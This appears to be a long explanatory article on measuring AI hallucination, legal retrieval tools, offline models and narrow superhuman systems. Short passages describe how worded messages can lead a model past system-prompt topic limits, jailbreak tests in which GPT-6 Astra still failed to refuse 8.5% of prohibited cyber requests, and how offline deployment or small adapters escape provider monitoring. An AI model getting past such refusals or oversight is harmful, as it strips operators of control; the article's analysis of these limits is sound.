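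The same report compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, which had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The newer model gave about 2 more right answers and about 2 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score did not change. Lowering a confidence threshold can have the same effect, and Artificial Analysis links the higher hallucination rate to Fable 5.1 attempting more questions.

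Models have nevertheless improved a great deal. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, and the best net score of any model was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on the original test, 44, according to the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues. Most of this gain comes from models being able to answer many more questions correctly, not from more caution, because a model that declines every question scores zero.

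These figures measure what models remember without looking anything up, so a chatbot that can search the web may do better or worse. The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources. The ranking also varies by subject. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business. A hospital should therefore not rely on an overall score, for the same reason it should not rely on an average conformal guarantee.

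### Systems that rarely answer

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original test, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%, also for a small model rather than a leading one.

A rate of 1% means that for every 100 questions MiniCPM5-1B failed to get right, it gave one wrong answer and either declined or partially answered the other 99. Such a small model can store few specialist facts, so it probably declined almost the whole test. A vendor could quote the 1% accurately, but describing MiniCPM5-1B as the most truthful model would be misleading.

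Pinecone, which sells a database for retrieval, made the same point with a spoof announcement of Luna, the first language model that never hallucinates. The company claimed to have trained Luna without any information. It said hallucinations fell to 0% as it gradually reduced the model's "assumed knowledge factor" to zero during training. In the spoof, Luna answers nearly every question with some version of "I don't know" and scores 0% on coding, completing tasks and usefulness.

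Luna would earn some credit on a real leaderboard. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an index of model intelligence, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. A model that declined every question would get nothing for accuracy and full marks for not hallucinating, for a total of 5 points out of 100.

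## Answering only from supplied documents

Many vendors use retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to give a chatbot missing information from a collection of documents instead of letting it decline to answer. Some vendors have claimed that a chatbot confined to reliable documents cannot make things up. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* cites Casetext, a legal software company, which advertised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answers from known, reliable sources or not at all.

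### How a document becomes an answer

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot, "Can I return a mattress that I bought in the sale?" A typical system goes through five steps, and an error is possible at each:

1. Software splits the shop's documents into short passages. If nobody uploaded the document with the rules on mattresses, no later step can make up for the missing document. Splitting can also separate a rule from its exception.
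2. The software indexes the passages. It usually turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These numbers do not show whether a passage is still valid, so last year's policy can look as relevant as this year's. The answer may then rest on an outdated source.
3. The software turns the question into numbers too and searches for the closest passages. It may find the wrong passage, such as one about mattress deliveries.
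4. It inserts the best few passages into the model's input. If it inserts four and the right one ranks fifth, the model never receives it.
5. The model writes an answer. It may misread "sale items can be exchanged but not returned" and tell the customer that returns are fine. It may also go beyond the passage, for example by promising a refund within five days when no document mentions a deadline.

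Retrieval restricts what the model reads, but the model can still write claims that the documents don't support. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 95 questions in 100, and the model reads it correctly 97% of the time. The model then answers about 92 questions correctly and misreads the passage for about 3. It should decline to answer the other 5, but it may guess. Shi and colleagues assume in their retrieval theorem that the search always finds the right passage and the model always reads it correctly.

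### Hallucination-free legal citations

The best-known independent test of this approach examined legal research tools. LexisNexis launched its chatbot Lexis+ AI in 2023, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In February 2024, Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims on three products in spring 2024. They registered their questions publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones that produced errors. There were 202, of four kinds:

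- 80 general research questions, including some from preparation material for the bar exam.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as whether disability law in one group of US states requires employers to accommodate an employee's difficulties with commuting.
- 22 questions with a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.
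- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote a particular court opinion.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, would count as a hallucination. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader, using only the written rules, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade for 85% of them.

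This definition is much broader than the one behind LexisNexis' promise, which requires only that a link lead to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep that promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) also argues that a cited source must not only be real but support the claim for the right jurisdiction and date. LexisNexis may have broken even its narrow promise, since Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

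The last column of this table is calculated from the published percentages and leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | about 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | over 17% | about half |

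All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, so retrieval probably helped. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was close to that of Lexis+ AI mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. When the two Thomson Reuters tools responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for an error. If errors were spread evenly over the words, Lexis+ AI's rate would have risen from 17% to roughly 26% had its answers been as long as Westlaw's. Length would then explain about half of the gap between them.

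### Where the legal tools went wrong

The products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could often work out the likely cause of a hallucination. Their examples include all five kinds of error:

- **Missing document.** The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case that another judge had decided.
- **Wrong passage.** For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.
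- **Outdated source.** Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as current law, and cited the decision that had overruled it.
- **Misreading.** Westlaw's tool stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. It attributed this to *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite.
- **Going beyond the passage.** Westlaw's tool referred to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

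The causes differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then misdescribed them.

### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only the company's other product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that Dahn's "nearly zero" claim referred to the untested product. The company then gave the researchers access, and they found that AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

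In a reply published by Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later proposed the word "errors" because many people use "hallucination" only for fabrication. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company wrote that it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations.

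Dahn's objection to the questions is fair. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones and did not claim to estimate how often a typical query goes wrong. But their study does refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and Dahn's own figure of 90% accuracy also refutes it, since one answer in ten would still be inaccurate.

LexisNexis later changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post about its citations, according to LLRX. One lawyer who had relied on the original promise was fined $3,500. More recently, LexisNexis has advertised that Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination.

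### Tests of newer tools

The Stanford figures describe products from spring 2024, and both companies have since released new ones. LLRX's 2026 article argues that the study is outdated and that today's tools are much better, although they still make errors. The old figures still circulate because little has replaced them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), for example, cites the result of about one error in six queries. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that researchers produce independent evaluations slowly, and that each covers particular tools and tasks at one moment.

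In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Both the specialist tools and ChatGPT were more accurate than lawyers (Legaltech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). This is good evidence that such tools are useful, but a tool can be more accurate than lawyers without having an error rate near zero. Krishnan of Vals AI said of the results that even with 70% accuracy, the remaining 30% would need human input (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*).

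The largest vendors are missing from these results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) notes that Lexis+ AI had also withdrawn from the parts of an earlier Vals test published in February 2025. Because vendors can withdraw before publication, the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole.

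Other evidence on the large vendors' newer tools is anecdotal. BeSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *United States v. Farris*, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. These reports show that errors still occur, but they give no error rate.

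In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) organised a larger test with the BBC, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged AI assistants' answers to questions about current affairs. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives the number of answers as more than 3,000. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

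These assistants can draw on the whole web, so the result does not show how a chatbot with a small, well-kept collection would perform. The EBU and BBC also report that, among answers the BBC judged, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one.

### Keeping a chatbot to one subject

Many companies want a chatbot that discusses only their business. The simplest method is to add an instruction to the system prompt, such as "Answer only questions about our furniture." The model processes this instruction as text, together with the customer's message. The instruction makes answers on other subjects less likely but does not block them, and a cleverly worded message may lead the model to ignore it.

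If the document store contains only the shop's policies, the search software cannot return a medical article, whatever the customer types. The system's construction guarantees this, but the guarantee covers only the retrieved passages. The model can still use what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues warn that it may even apply a general rule that was common in its training text instead of the special rule in the retrieved passage.

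Ask Practical Law AI gave a wrong answer even though it searched only guides written and maintained by Thomson Reuters' own legal editors. The researchers asked it when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, and it described the standard as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The three guides it cited all discussed this change, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

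The restriction also limited what the tool could answer. Magesh and colleagues attribute its 62% rate of incomplete answers to its small collection, which did not include the court decisions and statutes themselves.

Neither kind of limit makes an answer correct or removes abilities from the model's weights. A furniture shop's chatbot that discusses only furniture may run on a model that can write better software than any of the shop's staff.

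### When the user supplies the document

The case for document-based tools is strongest when the user supplies the document, for example to get a summary of a contract or to extract the date from an invoice. The system then does not need to search a collection, so it cannot pick the wrong document. It can still misread the text or add claims that are not in it.

The Stanford figures give a rough estimate of how often 2024 models misread difficult legal texts. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, or about 5% of all its queries. The same calculation gives about 20% for Westlaw's tool. These estimates are rough because one answer can have several causes.

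Simple, clean documents can produce far fewer errors, such as the roughly 1.4% in the experiment by Shi and colleagues with invented scientific facts.

Error rates also vary with the kind of source cited. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 14.8% of the models' references to laws were false or misquoted, compared with 66.9% of their references to precedents. Every model had a lower error rate when the prompt included both worked examples and legal provisions than when it included only examples.

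Extraction can also be checked in a way that answers to open questions cannot, because software can compare each extracted name, date or quotation with the document and reject anything that does not appear there word for word. This guarantees that the extracted text comes from the document, but the model may still extract the wrong item. For example, an invoice usually contains both an issue date and a due date, and either would pass the check. Summaries are harder to check because software has to determine whether two different wordings mean the same thing. Vendors often use another language model for this, and that model can also be wrong.

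## Running the model offline

A chatbot that answers only from supplied documents may still send every question to its provider's servers. Some vendors avoid this with an on-device model, which runs on the customer's own phone or computer. That device may still have an internet connection, while an offline model runs on a machine without one.

### What disconnection changes

Moving a model to an offline computer does not change its weights. Given the same tokens, it computes the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences. The move therefore does not supply facts the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday, or remove abilities it had on the provider's server, such as writing malware.

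Disconnecting the model changes the system around it. The system can no longer search the web or use tools on other computers, although a calculator or database on the same machine still works. The provider can no longer replace the model or edit the system prompt without the owner noticing, and no longer receives the owner's questions and documents.

The offline model often differs slightly from the one the provider runs. To fit a model on a phone, developers usually compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Apple's 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a phone model with about 3 billion weights, which Apple compressed from 16 bits per weight to an average of 3.7. This reduces its size from about 6 gigabytes to 1.4. Such compression often causes a moderate loss of quality, which Apple largely reversed with extra training. A vendor who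 tested the full model should therefore test the compressed one too.

### Privacy and reproducibility

Privacy is the best reason to run a model offline. If a machine has no connection, nothing a user types into it can reach the provider over a network. This is guaranteed only while the machine stays disconnected. An app could save a log of conversations and upload it when someone reconnects the machine. In 2026, some systems that their operators had described as isolated turned out to be connected to the internet because they were misconfigured.

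On-device processing gives weaker protection, because a connected device can still send data. Apple (2024) presents on-device processing as a way to protect privacy, but the same product uses a larger model on Apple's servers, so a buyer may want to ask which requests leave the device.

Running a model locally also makes its results easier to reproduce. An auditor who keeps the weights, software and settings can repeat a test on the same system a year later. With a hosted model, the provider may have changed the system in the meantime. *How far behind are open models* warns that companies hosting other developers' models may serve degraded copies, which would score lower on tests.

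However, an offline model's knowledge goes out of date, and it can't look up what has changed. Disconnecting a model can therefore increase its factual errors, even though its weights are the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that browsing tends to reduce hallucination because it lets a model look up what it does not know. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models which know little but recognise their limits may work well with external tools, since they can pass difficult questions to them. Offline, such a model can only decline to answer those questions, unless its owner has stored suitable documents on the same machine.

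### Repeatable answers can be wrong

An offline model can produce different outputs from the same input. At a temperature above zero, it draws its tokens at random. Even at zero, different chips or software versions may round numbers differently, which occasionally changes the most likely token. Owners who want identical answers need to keep the hardware, software and settings the same.

Random draws strongly affect small models' answers. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) tested models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights on questions they had shown they could answer correctly. On average, 80.9% of their answers were still wrong. The best model, phi4-14B, was wrong 66.4% of the time, and the worst, mistral-7B, was wrong 87.6% of the time.

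Removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero could make these results better or worse. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to the correct year a bridge opened, treating each year as a single token. If it assigns 30% to one wrong year and spreads the rest thinly, it will always give that wrong year. If it instead spreads the remaining 80% evenly over 40 wrong years, each gets 2%, and it will always give the correct year. The user gets the same answer every time in both cases, so consistency does not show whether the answer is true.

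Test results can be just as consistent. Jackson and colleagues ran their knowledge test ten times on a sample of models, and the scores barely varied. Yet 33 of the 36 models they tested gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

Repeatability is useful because a tester who finds an error can reproduce it and check whether a fix works. But a customer who words the question slightly differently may get a different answer.

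### How small models differ from large ones

Phones and ordinary computers have room only for fairly small models. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows the effect of size well. The smaller one has about 20 billion weights and fits on a good gaming computer, while the larger has about 120 billion. OpenAI tested both without web access on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

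| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | about 2% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | about 31% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | about 21% |

The larger model answered about 2.5 times as many questions correctly on SimpleQA and almost twice as many on PersonQA. But on PersonQA it gave only about 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, because it also left fewer questions unanswered. On SimpleQA, the smaller model almost always gave an answer, and it was usually wrong.

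Size helps more with some errors than with others. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion weights with larger commercial ones. On average, the smaller models failed to recognise the person or thing in the question about 55% of the time, compared with 12% for the larger ones. Errors about specific details fell much less, and about 40% of the better models' answers still contained a single hallucinated fact.

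*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) finds a similar pattern in programming. When prompts asked for something that theory rules out, such as a program that solves the halting problem, the hallucination rate fell from 84% in the group of smallest models to 32% in the group of largest models. When prompts used plausible names for things that do not exist, such as software packages, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. The two gpt-oss models had the same overall rate, 46%. An online system can check whether a package exists in a public registry, but an offline system needs its own copy of the registry's package list.

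Whether a model declines when it lacks an answer depends on its training as well as its size. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini did. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that larger models usually knew more but were not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of the larger Kimi K2 because it had one of the lowest hallucination rates. A buyer who needs a small offline model should therefore look for one that declines often enough, and check how many questions it still answers.

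### Apple's news summaries

Apple used a local model to condense several notifications into a short summary, and the model made things up. In December 2024, some readers saw a false summary under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes another case, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested".

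In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

These summaries almost certainly came from a model on the readers' own devices. According to Apple's technical report, the company uses its on-device model to summarise emails, messages and notifications, and Willison understood the feature the same way. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors either, because the model had the headline in its input and its summary still contradicted it.

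Apple had trained the summariser on examples written by its larger server model, and filtered out summaries that the original text did not support. It had also added training examples to stop the small model from answering questions in a message instead of summarising it. Before release, Apple's graders still rated 10.0% of the notification summaries "poor". That rating also covers bad grammar, missing information and wrong formatting, so it does not give the rate of false statements. Even if only 1% of summaries were false, a phone that showed 20 a day would show a false one about every five days.

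Willison concluded that publishing headline summaries without human review is irresponsible. On-device processing makes such review difficult, because editors can't see a summary that a phone writes privately for its owner. The owner can open the original article, but then the summary has saved little time. Apple had to withdraw the feature through a software update, which a phone that never goes online would not receive.

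### No fixed limit on ability

An offline system can also be superhuman. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, plays better than any human on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. How capable an offline language model can be depends on the weights its owner can obtain and the hardware available to run them, and both keep improving.

Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the models offline. The research organisation Epoch AI compares these open-weight models with closed ones using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

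Open-weight models' lag behind leading models varies by subject. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber skills. The true lag may be longer, because *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then really be nearly eight. Even so, an offline model could soon match what a leading company's model can do today.

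The best open-weight models generally need expensive servers, which a company or government can also keep offline. Epoch AI's latest estimate for home computers, from August 2025, found that models running on one top gaming graphics card, priced under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

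For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, can run on a home computer. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. People with doctorates in the relevant field average 65%, according to Artificial Analysis. So a model on a home computer could beat typical experts on this test over a year ago, though that does not make it a better scientist.

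Software can also improve while the hardware stays the same. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. That is a large improvement. The article describes it as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but an index of test scores can't show that one model is 4.7 times as intelligent as another. Models that run on phones are improving too. Apple's newest on-device models include one with 20 billion weights, which saves computing power by using only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time.

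Owners can also make a particular offline model more capable, because local tools, stored documents, longer reasoning and further training all work without a connection. Further training can add little to a model's size. For each task, Apple adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves but leaves the original weights untouched. An adapter for Apple's 3-billion-weight model takes up tens of megabytes, a few percent of the model's size. Someone could carry one to an offline computer on a memory stick, and a vendor that checked only whether the original weights had changed would miss it.

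A provider that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it, block accounts and withdraw the model. Once the model runs offline on someone else's computer, the provider has no connection to that computer, so it loses these controls and can no longer read the owner's documents.

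## Whether a system built for one task can be superhuman

Stockfish plays better chess than any human and can do nothing else, so a narrow purpose does not by itself keep a system below human level. A vendor may still argue that a program built for one job merely follows its programmers' instructions and so cannot do the job better than they could, an argument older than electronic computers.

### Lovelace's objection

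In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it could not originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew. She had no evidence that a machine could learn, but this does not show that no machine could. He also replied to the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do.

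He blamed the claim on a mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, take only a few pages and determine the result of perfect play from every position, yet no player can work out the best move in most positions.

Lovelace's statement can therefore be true without limiting how well a machine performs. If a programmer orders a machine to search for winning moves, it may follow the order exactly and still find moves the programmer would have missed.

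### A checkers program that beat its author

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reports that in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, a computer could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and chose its move assuming the opponent would also play well. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the difference in pieces, and the program used 16 of them at a time. It learned how much weight to give each feature and whether that feature should raise or lower the score.

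The program learned partly by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If looking further ahead showed that Alpha had scored a position too low, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. When Alpha won, Beta used Alpha's weights in the next game. After 28 games, the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player".

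Samuel still had to define the goal, but doing so did not limit the program to his own level of skill. If he had reversed the sign of the score for pieces, the program would have learned to give its pieces away, and would have kept getting better at it.

However, the program was not superhuman. In those 28 games it did not learn to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel wrote in his 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

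### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used self-play to go much further. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it started with random weights and the rules of the game, and trained without any human games. The training repeats these steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability, *p*, and predicts the result of the game as a number, *v*, between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
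2. A search simulates 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network considers promising and moves that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that begin with a given move is called π.
3. The program chooses a move according to these shares. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then give the result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or 1.
4. The training software adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

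*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search uses 480 of its 800 simulations on it. π is then 60%, so training pushes the network's 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from this better estimate and can use more of its simulations on good moves. Finished games help correct mistakes, because if a type of position keeps leading to losses, the network learns to predict a loss there.

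The programmers specified the rules, the form of the network, the search and the loss, but not which moves to play. Nothing in the loss depends on how well people play, so training has no reason to stop at the human level. (Whether a system that learns from human examples can also pass that level is a separate question.)

For chess, the training in the 2017 paper took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. The final paper of 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports longer matches:

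| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | Elmo | 91.2% wins |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | 61% wins |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while searching about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

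All three opponents were programs, so these matches are only indirect evidence that AlphaZero is superhuman. The evidence is still very strong, since Stockfish was already better than any human. In Go, after 30 hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Games suit this method unusually well because a computer can play millions of them and score each one exactly. Developers of a program that designs medicines can't test millions of candidates on patients, so they need a score that is easier to obtain, and the program may become very good at raising that score without producing better medicines.

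### A diagnostic system and 21 doctors

Superhuman performance is harder to establish in medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short description of the patient and can ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. Another language model with the full case file supplies the answers and test results.

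The most accurate version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. They diagnosed 19.9% correctly on average, and the best of them reached 41%.

The different sets of cases do not explain this gap, because MAI-DxO did about as well on the recent ones. But the comparison favoured the system in other ways:

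- All the doctors were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist.
- The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. This stopped them from looking up the published answers, but also deprived them of help that they would have at work.
- The journal chooses cases that are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not show how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none.

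The result is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats individual generalists who work from memory on very hard cases. Nori and colleagues call its performance superhuman, but they did not compare it with specialists or a hospital team, so the result doesn't show that MAI-DxO outperforms the best human diagnosticians. It is also weak evidence of how the system would perform in everyday clinical practice.

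### Trained for one task or deployed for one task

MAI-DxO is also narrow in a different way from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's chess network learned only chess, while MAI-DxO runs on a general language model, OpenAI's o3 in its best results, and prompts it to play five doctors who debate the case. One proposes diagnoses and another looks for evidence against them. Nori and colleagues did not change the model's weights. With only a short prompt, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases by itself, so most of the system's ability came from a model that can also write software or discuss history.

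A vendor could describe a system as "built for one task" whether the developer trained the weights for that task or deployed a general model for it. A system trained for one task may have no other significant abilities. A general model still has its other abilities in the weights, and only instructions, trained refusals or filters keep users from them.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much a restricted product can leave out. It is the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description does not compare Astra with the best human hackers, but few developers would want to give the public such an ability.

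According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra was limited at launch to defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reserve the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. Both groups use a product called Astra, but what each can do with it depends on the safeguards.

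OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of these safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses separate classifiers to look for abuse, and also checks for abuse afterwards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*).

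That is a big improvement, but it is a test result, and 8.5% of the requests still got past the refusals. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards may catch some of them. OpenAI also warned that stricter safeguards might block legitimate work, Axios reports.

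### What narrow training guarantees

A system trained for one task can come with a much stronger guarantee. The input to AlphaZero's chess network is an 8 × 8 board with 119 numbers for each square. These numbers encode the current and earlier positions of the pieces, and details such as whether a player may still castle. The output is a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves and a prediction of the game's result.

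This chess network cannot write a biology paper, because it has no way to receive the request or output the text. Someone could assign a word to each move and read its games as text, but the text would be nonsense because the network learned only which moves win.

Narrow outputs alone would not confine a system to one task. Jev, for instance, returns only choices, scores and probabilities, but a developer can ask it about almost any subject. A general language model is even less restricted, because text can express a chess move, a biology paper or a working cyberattack. Even if its developer removed biology from the training data, its outputs could still express a biology paper.

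The guarantee also covers only one set of weights, not the method that produced them. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. But anyone with the algorithm and enough computing power could train another network for Go, or for any other task that software can simulate and score.

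A narrow system can also be harmful. A program trained only to break into computers could not write a biology paper either, but it could still harm the owners of those computers.

### Accepting superhuman ability and restricting its use

Some proposals accept that AI systems will become superhuman and restrict their autonomy or goals instead. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI and one of the researchers behind MAI-DxO, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wants systems that far exceed people at specific problems, such as medical diagnosis, but work within limits people set and without much autonomy.

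This proposal gives no assurance that a system will stay below human level, since the aim is to exceed it. Developers also need a way to enforce the proposal's limits. If they build such systems on top of a general model, as Microsoft built MAI-DxO, the limits will depend on the same kinds of instructions and filters as Astra's limits do.

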